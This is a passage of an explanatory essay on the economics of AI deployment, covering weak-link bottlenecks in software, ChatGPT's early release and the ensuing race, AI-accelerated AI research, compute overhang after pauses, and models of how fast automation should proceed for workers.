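Software is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers tools that suggest code as people type, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task alone and hand it back for review.

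The study matched each person who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many supposed non-users from the same year might have been using AI privately. It also tested whether people simply adopt new tools when they are about to work harder. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features were busier for only a few weeks, while the effects of the AI tools lasted at least 30 weeks.

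With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling gains with a version of the weak-link formula. If AI multiplies the work at one stage by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

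(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1 per cent. The results for the code-suggestion tool fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25. With these values, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 59 per cent. Five stages separate lines of code from releases, and by the last of them the gain from unlimited code is less than 10 per cent.

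Agents do better than the code-suggestion tool because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may therefore narrow as AI takes on more of the process. In their data, newer tools already help with more stages, so a forecast based only on the code-suggestion tool would have been too pessimistic.

Developers can release more software without people using more of it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out most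 software that companies build for their own use, where some of the benefit may be.

*Who is using AI to code* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect on coding itself. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6 per cent. Demirer and colleagues measured what happened to people who took up particular tools, including recent agents, so the two studies estimate different effects.

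### Whether agents can clear their own path

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They argue that people and organisations can change only so fast, and that developers often have to learn from real use, which takes time when mistakes are dangerous. For example, a self-driving car company can't find out how its cars handle rare accidents just by improving the software, and it has to test the cars without killing people.

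Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI that could join a company like a new remote employee, using a computer, reading documents and joining video calls. A firm could use such a system with much less special software, and might not have to redesign its work first. Firms might skip weaker systems and then adopt this one quickly, so its effects would come suddenly.

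AI agents can probably shorten some steps. The insurance company could ask one to write the software that connects the claims model to its old records, and another to plan the reorganisation. Cunningham and colleagues add that if AI raises output, the extra income can pay for computing power and data, which might remove other bottlenecks. But an agent can't make parliament vote sooner or accept legal responsibility for a wrongful refusal. If agents remove the bottlenecks that respond to effort, the ones that remain are more likely to depend on fixed dates. Total delays could then get shorter while pass-through falls. Suppose reorganisation takes one year instead of ten and can start before the 2034 law. The effects then come in 2034 if AI arrives in 2030, or in 2036 if it arrives in 2035, instead of 2040 or 2045. Both dates are much sooner, but AI arriving five years earlier now brings the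 effects forward by only two years, a pass-through of 40 per cent.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay. In a 2023 survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, respondents expected machines to be able to outperform people at every task in 2047 and labour to be fully automated in 2116, 69 years later. However, a large effect on the economy would require far less than the full automation of every job.

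The changes between surveys are harder to explain. From the 2022 survey to the 2023 one, the median date moved 13 years earlier for the machines and 48 years earlier for full automation. If the first change had caused all of the second, pass-through would be about 370 per cent. More likely, respondents had also changed their minds about how fast AI would spread, or their answers about the distant future are not very stable. Sarma and colleagues note that question wording can shift these estimates by 10 to 15 years.

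### Adoption and output so far

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on what surveys count. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues reported in 2024 that the share using AI to produce goods or services had risen from 3.7 to 5.4 per cent in five months. By the end of 2025 the share was about 18 per cent, partly because the Bureau had broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function.

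Surveys of workers show much wider use but differ on the trend. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, the share of people using generative AI at work is still rising towards 50 per cent in two of these surveys and falling in another. A worker who asks a chatbot to improve one email may count as a user in such a survey, even if her company has not reorganised anything.

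Few firms report that AI has had much effect on their profits. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people in 105 countries in 2025, and 88 per cent said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one function. Only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it at less than 5 per cent. These are managers' own estimates, and firms can have trouble separating the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same year.

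For the economy as a whole, the Stanford lab tracks 12 signs of the explosive growth that advanced AI might cause. As of May 2026, the lab found no evidence for seven of them, mild evidence for three and strong evidence for two, according to a research note in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). In July, its tracker page, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), listed no evidence for six, mild evidence for four and strong evidence for two. The six included growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity.

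The lab compares recent figures with thousands of simulations based on how each series behaved up to 2019. It counts a figure above 95 per cent of the simulations as strong evidence. But the simulations assume that any earlier trend stopped in 2010, so a series that has kept rising can pass the test. The two series that pass are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence that AI has changed anything.

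A Federal Reserve research note (2026) also finds only limited signs of a broad change in output and employment, although financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI. Investors can buy shares in a chip company the day they hear about a new model, without waiting for insurers to reorganise or parliament to pass a law. If AI arrives five years early, share prices and spending on data centres may respond almost immediately, years before what most businesses produce changes.

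## How early deployment affects later AI development

AI companies use new data centres to train their next models, so releasing AI early can bring later AI forward too. This is a feedback loop, since each round of development helps to produce the next. Its strength depends on how much each round earns compared with the last. Suppose a company releases a model early and earns an extra $1 billion. It spends the money on a better model, which earns another $500 million, and the improvements that this pays for earn $250 million. If earnings keep halving, the total never exceeds $2 billion, so the early release speeds up development only to a limited extent. If each round instead earned 20 per cent more than the last, spending would keep growing until the company ran out of customers, chips or electricity.

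Deployment can affect later AI through investment, competition, data from users and the use of AI in AI research. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-documented example.

### The chatbots that companies held back

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least two other companies had similar technology but had chosen not to release it. Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, had finished training its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held Claude back for more safety tests because he feared that releasing it would set off a race.

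Google had a language model called LaMDA. In December 2022, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company could do much the same as OpenAI but had more reputation to lose, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. Search Engine Land reports that Google executives also worried that a chatbot summarising websites would draw readers away from those sites and worsen the company's disputes with publishers.

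OpenAI had also planned to wait, and to release a stronger model, GPT-4, along with a few chatbots in early 2023. Then executives told staff to release a chatbot based on the older GPT-3.5 in two weeks, partly because some feared that a rival would release one first (Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*). Inside Retail reports that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, and that rumours of Anthropic's project led Altman to speed up in mid-November. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, Claude may have helped start the race that Amodei was trying to avoid, even though the public couldn't use the model.

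Some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

### Revenue and investment

A successful product brings in revenue and persuades investors that the next one will sell. The company can then buy more chips and hire more researchers. Microsoft had agreed a $1 billion deal with OpenAI by 2020. It invested another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's reported valuation rose to $29 billion during what Fortune called an investor frenzy. Investors also funded OpenAI's competitors, and by 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion.

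Investors' expectations matter more to this loop than current sales do. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025 but was counting on raising another $100 billion. The loop can therefore work quickly, but can also break quickly if a new model disappoints investors.

Other factors weaken this effect more gradually. AI companies probably collect only a small share of the value their products create, since many people would give up a chatbot only if they were paid much more than it costs them. Local opposition can also stop companies from building data centres they have the money for. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

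More investment doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power for training AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, long before ChatGPT. Keeping up that pace was becoming very expensive. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected leading models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion. The investment that followed ChatGPT may have kept the growth in computing power from slowing.

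### Rivalry among firms and states

A release can also push competitors to release products sooner and spend more, which can force the first company to hurry as well. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release and gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz. It announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic released Claude in March. In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a code red because Google's Gemini was catching up. He postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

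Amodei compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies might make $5 billion each if both spent another year on testing. If only one released now, it would make $8 billion and the other would make $1 billion. If both released now, they would make $3 billion each. Each company would make more by releasing now, whatever the other did, so both would release now and make $3 billion instead of $5 billion.

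However, Fortune (2023) points out that in 2022 Microsoft could use OpenAI's tools to improve the workplace software it sold, while the benefits to Google were less clear. Google had a good reason to wait, because a chatbot might draw people away from its search engine. Once people could use ChatGPT instead, waiting no longer protected the search business. An early release can therefore speed up even a rival that would have preferred nobody to release anything.

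The loop is weaker if rivals are already working as fast as they can, or if they expect a hurried product to hurt them more than a late one. Google's early AI products badly embarrassed the company. Its search summaries, for example, told people to eat glue and rocks. But Gemini had 650 million monthly users by October 2025, so the damage didn't last.

Governments can also join the race to develop AI. Jack Clark, then Anthropic's policy chief, told a forum at the US Capitol that it would be foolish to underestimate China, and called on the government to invest in computing infrastructure. This request came from a company, so it is weaker evidence of a race between states than a government changing its budget because of a foreign product would be. A release can also lead governments to slow AI development. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried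 about for years.

### Data and experience from users

A chatbot's users provide questions, corrections and examples of its mistakes, which the developer can use to train the next model. A better model may then attract more users. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that most of what people call progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, an early release could speed up development even if it made no money.

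After millions of requests to improve an email, a developer probably learns very little from another one. Companies can also get data without releasing anything, by paying experts to write it or by building practice tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's head start with chatbots didn't stop Google's Gemini from catching up, which is some evidence that having users first isn't a decisive advantage. But Google also had excellent researchers and billions of people using its other products, so it is hard to say how much the lack of chatbot data held it back.

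### If OpenAI had waited until March

The effect of ChatGPT's early release depends on what would have happened without it. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, the release came about four months early. Many of the same things might have happened that spring, and the reaction might even have been stronger, because GPT-4 was a better model.

If OpenAI had released nothing, another company might soon have done so. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He was speaking with hindsight, though, and had a reason to suggest that Google had not been far behind. Amodei told an interviewer that the world probably gained "a few months" because Anthropic waited, NDTV reports.

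We also don't know how much would have been invested without ChatGPT's release. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI came after the release, but the release may not have caused all of that investment. Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner, and a deal that large takes time to negotiate, so talks may have started before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

ChatGPT's early release may have had a more lasting effect on which company led the market. Amodei thinks that by waiting, Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Three years after its release, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and many people used its name to mean AI. But this case is weak evidence about a ten-year shift, because the few competing companies and their chips stay much the same over four months, while most of that could change over ten years.

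### AI that speeds up AI research

When advanced AI arrives early, a company's researchers can use it immediately, even if the company doesn't release it. Limits on public access, which several companies imposed in 2026, therefore don't stop companies from using AI to develop better AI, though they may reduce the money and data available for that work.

Cunningham and colleagues study when AI would keep speeding up its own development even if its developer added no more staff or training computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

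Their condition uses algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. It is:

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They put c, the response of AI's capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, at about 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The last term, u, is how much research effort rises with each extra point, and it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive than the older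 one did.

When developers make their algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, the next improvement is harder to find, and with r at 1 they need 1 per cent more research effort to keep the same pace. If u is 15 per cent, the better AI supplies all of that extra effort. If u is 9 per cent, it raises research effort by only about 0.6 per cent, and the rest has to come from more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since February 2025, each one-point rise in the index has increased the productivity of Anthropic's engineers by 9 per cent. In a survey, the engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points over the period, and 16 increases of 9 per cent multiply to about four. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate,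 but they also expect each new point to add more than the last, so an average over the whole period may understate the present effect.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough.

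The companies' own measures, all of them self-reported, suggest that AI is becoming more useful to their researchers:

- Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers added each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- It also compared AI with human researchers in making research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had done so 50 per cent of the time.
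- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improved. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers could write far more code while releasing only a little more software. OpenAI's figure measures computing power used, which could rise a hundredfold from a very small share. METR, a testing organisation, surveyed technical workers not drawn from any single laboratory, who estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

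An experiment at METR gives a reason for caution about how much AI agents can speed up AI development. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but people kept finding them for longer. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so results could differ for later agents or other tasks.

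More ideas may also help less if researchers lack the computers to test them. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. Some algorithms are also useful only with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. But developers may have produced such algorithms because they expected more computing power every year, and with fewer chips they might look for algorithms that need less.

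Weak links can also make a speed-up in AI research temporary. If training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one, the computing power needed for training falls by half at most.

The strength of the loop affects whether an early start changes the path of events as well as their pace. A company that reaches the threshold three months before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they reach it. Like MacAskill, Cunningham and colleagues worry about how much power such a lead could bring. Workers would have to change jobs faster, institutions could fall behind, and developers would have less time to add safeguards. Mathematics and software might also advance much faster than work whose results are harder to check.

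### Whether delay causes a sudden jump

So far, early deployment has made later AI come sooner and perhaps faster. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argues that it could also make later progress smoother. He favours reaching AGI soon but then moving slowly from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. He thinks starting early makes this slow transition more likely because it leaves less of an overhang, meaning fewer unused resources, such as chips, that could suddenly make AI more capable.

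Suppose governments stop all training of more capable models for two years. Each year during the pause, chips improve so that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and algorithms improve so that the same result takes a third as much computing. By the end, a dollar buys about 17.6 times (1.4² × 3²) as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A company with the same budget as before could then make up two years of progress in one training run.

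This assumes that chipmakers and researchers would carry on as before if AI companies stopped expanding. But these companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so chipmakers might invest less. Researchers couldn't test new algorithms on larger models, and some would take other jobs. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| During the two-year halt | Calculation | Effective compute per dollar at the end |
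|---|---|---|
| Chips gain 1.4 times a year, algorithms 3 times | 1.4² × 3² | 17.6 times |
| Chips gain 1.2 times a year, algorithms 1.5 times | 1.2² × 1.5² | 3.2 times |
| Chips gain 1.4 times a year, algorithms don't improve | 1.4² | 2.0 times |

If investors have also lost interest and budgets have halved, the 3.2 falls to 1.6. Building data centres and preparing a large training run also take time, which spreads out any remaining jump.

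AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what follows a two-year halt. Developers might catch up with where they would have been, causing a sudden jump but almost no lasting delay. Or they might continue at the old rate from where they stopped, causing a two-year delay but no jump. The actual outcome would probably be somewhere in between.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside event caused a pause and a rapid recovery followed. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while aircraft makers went on to develop jet engines. Drivers put jet engines in cars in the 1960s, and the record rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite return to its earlier trend and soon stalled again.

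Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They lifted the ban a year later but adopted strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI development would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump ahead.

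History may be a poor guide here, because few technologies have stopped completely while their most important input kept improving. A reader of AI Impacts suggests that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would get cheaper even during a pause. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, proposes the naval treaties that limited battleships between the world wars as an example of overhang. After the treaties ended, the United States built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers, but it was then at war and would have built many ships even if there had been no treaties.

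Companies can also build up a backlog of products they have chosen not to release. Amodei called his decision to keep Claude from the public a "one-time overhang". Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Google had announced Bard and both Claude and GPT-4 were available. This looked like a sudden leap to the public, partly because companies had developed some of the technology earlier without releasing it.

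Early deployment may reduce an overhang of existing chips, but it also attracts money for new ones. If OpenAI uses up the spare chips in 2030 and its success persuades investors to pay for ten times as many by 2032, the next models could improve as suddenly as they would have after a halt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* largely supports Altman's view but accepts that a sudden increase in capital could cause a jump, as could a ban on large training runs. The investment that followed ChatGPT is a reason to take the first risk seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed several other ways a pause could backfire.

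## Why the speed of automation matters to workers

If AI improves suddenly, firms may replace workers faster than those workers can find other jobs. Suppose insurers will eventually need 30 per cent fewer claims clerks, and 3 per cent of clerks leave each year to retire or do something else. If insurers stop hiring and make the reduction over ten years, about 26 of every 100 clerks will leave on their own, and insurers will have to lay off only about four. If they make it over three years, about nine will leave on their own, and insurers will have to lay off about 21. The occupation ends up the same size, but the faster change causes more than five times as many layoffs.

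An earlier start doesn't have this effect by itself. If the ten years begin in 2030 instead of 2040, insurers still lay off about four clerks in every hundred. But insurers who knew two years in advance that AI was coming could stop hiring before it arrived, and twelve years of departures would cover all 30 jobs. If AI arrives sooner than anyone forecast, they don't have those two years.

The speed of automation depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly firms adopt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both among the main influences on how much AI will disrupt work.

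### A temporary tax on automation

A layoff does less harm if the worker soon finds another job that pays as well. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies what governments should do when finding one takes many years. In its model, a new technology can do certain groups of jobs, such as data entry, at a cost that falls over time. Wages in those jobs fall too, because firms won't pay a clerk more than the machine costs. Wages elsewhere rise, and displaced workers move to the better-paid jobs at a steady rate. Everyone's wages are higher in the long run, but people who haven't moved yet are worse off.

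A tax on the technology keeps wages in the affected jobs higher in the meantime. The best tax rate at any moment is:

τ = Σ (W / m) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ ln w / ∂ ln k)

The formula adds up one term for each group of workers. W is the group's total wages, and m is what firms spend on the technology. χ measures how much good an extra dollar would do for someone in the group, and χ̄ is the average for all workers. The last factor is the percentage by which the group's wages fall when firms use 1 per cent more of the technology.

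For example, suppose clerks' total wages equal what firms spend on the technology, and an extra dollar does a clerk 20 per cent more good than it does the average worker. If 1 per cent more technology lowers clerks' wages by 0.3 per cent, their term in the tax formula is 1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Once half the clerks have moved to other jobs, the term falls to 3 per cent if nothing else changes. When they have all moved, the tax no longer helps anyone and should be zero.

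Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985, the growth of Chinese imports after 1991, and Colombia's removal of trade barriers from 1990. They chose rates of job-changing that reproduced the losses other economists had measured. If 2.7 per cent of workers in the affected jobs change jobs each year, about three-quarters are still there after ten years, not counting retirements. In the table, a welfare loss of 3 per cent is as bad as having 3 per cent less to spend every year.

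| | Routine jobs | Chinese imports | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who change to other jobs each year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Their welfare loss without a gradual policy | 1–3% | 10–12% | 10–12% |
| Best tax or tariff at the start | 7–16% | 6–15% | 6–14% |
| Improvement for affected workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
| Cost to other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

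The ranges cover different assumptions about whether workers can save, borrow and share risks. (The paper's introduction gives narrower ranges of 7.5 to 10 per cent for routine jobs and 5 to 10 per cent for Chinese imports.) If workers can do all three, the tax on routine automation starts at 7 per cent and falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010. If the tax also makes workers less eager to move, the government should phase it out faster. The abstract of the 2022 draft already recommended temporary taxes and a slower reform in Colombia, but gave no tax rates.

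When workers can save, the best policy is to hold back almost all automation for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo note that this amounts to announcing the technology and promising to introduce it gradually from the sixth year, which gives people time to save and look for other work. When AI arrives unexpectedly early, workers lose this time unless a government delays deployment.

Colombia's tariff reform is the closest comparison to a government deciding how fast to permit AI that already exists, because the foreign goods already existed and tariffs kept them out. The government cut these tariffs by about 45 percentage points on average in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should have kept about a quarter of the original protection until 2000. The quick reform would have been best only if about 20 per cent of affected workers could change jobs each year. But their calculation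 leaves out the risks that made the government hurry. It had originally planned a gradual reform, but feared that firms would not believe in a slow one and that opponents might stop it halfway.

### When workers can't borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax makes sense for a government that values an extra dollar more when it goes to people who have lost income. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) argue that even a government that doesn't care about equality should slow automation, because displaced workers can't borrow enough.

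Suppose a former clerk earns $25,000 while she retrains and expects to earn $45,000 in five years. She would like to borrow against her future salary, but no bank will lend to her. She needs cash so badly that she would give up $100 today only for at least $150 next year. The shareholders of her old firm have savings and would accept $105. If automating now leaves people with $100 less this year and $120 more next year, the shareholders think it is worthwhile, but the clerk would be worse off even if she received the whole $120. Firms decide based on the shareholders' trade-off, so they automate too early.

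Beraja and Zorzi show that a government could, in principle, correct this and help displaced workers without leaving others worse off. Their February 2023 draft fits a fuller model to American data. Without a tax, automation takes 15 years to get halfway to its final level, and the best policy stretches this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. In this model, workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 per cent in welfare, but other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent.

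The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The estimated overall welfare gain fell from 4 per cent in the 2022 draft to 0.20 per cent in the 2023 draft. Olson (2022) reported in a news article that the research called for halving the speed of automation. The published abstract says, without giving a figure, that the best speed is "considerably lower" than the market's.

### A queue for retraining

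In both models, changing jobs is equally easy whether a thousand people are looking or a million. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that retraining may work less well when many people need it at once, which would strengthen the case for automating slowly. This could matter a great deal with AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations, finds that AI is improving across many kinds of work at once, rather than suddenly mastering a few tasks. Workers may therefore get some warning, but a clerk who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI is getting better at bookkeeping too.

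*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, fixes the share of jobs that firms eventually automate and varies only how quickly they do it. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. When adoption is fastest, the share of all workers losing their jobs each year is the final share of jobs automated times the adoption speed, divided by four. If firms eventually automate 30 per cent of jobs at a speed of 0.4, 3 per cent of workers lose their jobs in the worst year. If the speed doubles to 0.8, 6 per cent do.

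Displaced workers in the model join a queue for retraining. When they join much faster than they leave for new jobs, more of them give up looking for work permanently. The pace of automation therefore also changes the path, since two countries that automate the same jobs at different speeds can end up with different numbers of people in work. Wages may hide this damage. After a fast transition, people who still have jobs may eventually earn more because so many of their competitors have left the workforce.

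Levy Yeyati finds that the best speed of automation is above zero but below what firms would choose, because each firm ignores how its layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. Better retraining raises the best speed. However, the model assumes a formula for how quickly workers give up looking for work. If they come back when hiring recovers, much of the permanent harm disappears.

### Whether fast automation could reduce demand

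People who lose their jobs buy less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their own profits, because each firm bears only part of the lost sales that its layoffs cause.

Suppose, using the proportions in the paper's example, that AI can do for $15,000 a job that costs $50,000 when a person does it. Replacing the worker saves her employer $35,000, but she then spends $17,500 less on the industry's products. If the industry has ten equal firms, her employer loses only $1,750 of those sales. It will therefore automate any job that costs less than $33,250 to convert, although the ten firms together would profit only from converting jobs that cost less than $17,500. As a result, they automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their combined profit. A monopolist would not over-automate in this way,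 because it would bear the whole loss in sales.

This model does not specify when layoffs happen, so their speed matters only if it changes the share of workers' lost income that new jobs or benefits replace. That share is 30 per cent in the example. If slower layoffs gave people time to find work and raised it to 80 per cent, the lost spending would fall from $17,500 to $5,000 per job.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models how the problem could feed on itself. AI reduces workers' share of income, they spend less, and firms with weak sales cut costs by using more AI. New kinds of work for people push the other way. If those jobs appear fast enough, workers' share of income doesn't fall at all. If they don't, it may settle at a lower level or, above a certain rate of AI progress, collapse towards zero. Leaving new jobs out, Chen gives that threshold as:

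g* = ((1 − βc) / (βc)) × f′

g* is the annual growth in AI's capabilities, β is how strongly firms respond to weak sales by automating, and c is the share of wages that workers spend. The last term, f′, is how much AI progress directly increases automation. With Chen's values of 0.3, 0.85 and 0.15, the threshold is about 44 per cent a year, and new jobs raise it slightly. Chen describes growth of 40 per cent as explosive, but by this formula it falls just short.

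The threshold depends heavily on the assumed value of β, dropping to 20 per cent if β is 0.5 and rising to 73 per cent if it is 0.2. AI capability also has no natural unit, so it is hard to know what 40 per cent growth would look like. The equation in the printed proof implies that faster direct replacement of workers makes the economy more stable, which is the opposite of what is stated in the text.

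Chen calls the work a stress test rather than a forecast, and most of its results are mild. Chen ran 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions. In the middle result, new jobs absorbed displaced workers, but about 14 per cent of the simulations produced a severe crisis. That share depends on the ranges Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. Chen assumes that owners spend only 15 per cent of their income, although other estimates are 30 to 40 per cent. Chen also assumes that falling prices don't make up for lost wages. In the simulations, large government transfers prevent the collapse if they begin within six months.

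### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. If AI could give reliable medical advice in 2030 but a rule to protect jobs keeps it off the market until 2035, people who can't afford a doctor go without that advice for another five years. Many of them may live in countries where the rule doesn't protect any jobs.

A small gain for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced the welfare of the affected workers, 1.6 per cent of the American workforce, by 10 to 12 per cent and raised everyone else's by 0.6 per cent. If every worker's percentage change counts equally, the total gain is about three times the total loss.

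Poorer people may gain more than average when goods get cheaper. Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal, in *Measuring the Unequal Gains from Trade* (2016), estimated that ending international trade would cost people near the bottom of the income distribution 63 per cent of their real income, on average across countries, compared with 28 per cent near the top. But Kirill Borusyak and Xavier Jaravel later found that cheaper imports benefit rich and poor American consumers about equally. Whether AI would especially help poorer consumers depends on whether it lowers the price of things they buy, such as basic legal help, or mainly the price of things companies buy.

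Lehr and Restrepo's results also support fast technological progress. They calculate that if the technology for routine jobs had improved 50 per cent more slowly, overall welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower, even with no tax to help displaced workers. For Chinese imports the figure is 0.05 per cent. A small tax on a technology prevents only its least valuable uses and raises money the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no money. In their model, faster progress is always better if the government sets the right tax, because the tax can imitate slower progress whenever that would help. The model therefore supports deploying some kinds of AI gradually, but not delaying the invention of AI.

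A tax can also vary by type of technology. In one version of their model, the best tax rate in 1996 was 4.5 per cent for technology that replaced clerks and 6.1 per cent for technology that replaced factory workers. A government could similarly discourage AI that replaces insurance clerks without delaying AI that advises patients who have no doctor.

If the government could directly compensate workers for the wages they lose to automation, it wouldn't need to slow automation down, and the tax in Lehr and Restrepo's formula would fall to zero. But it is hard to identify the people who lost their jobs to AI rather than for some other reason. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that workers lost to Chinese competition. Beraja and Zorzi estimate in a 2023 draft that wage supplements would have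 to be about $20,000 per affected worker to help as much as slower automation would, which is far more in total than the government spends on that programme. This is a reason to prefer slowing automation if the programme stays as it is, but a government that expects advanced AI could also build a better one.

### What happened to workers

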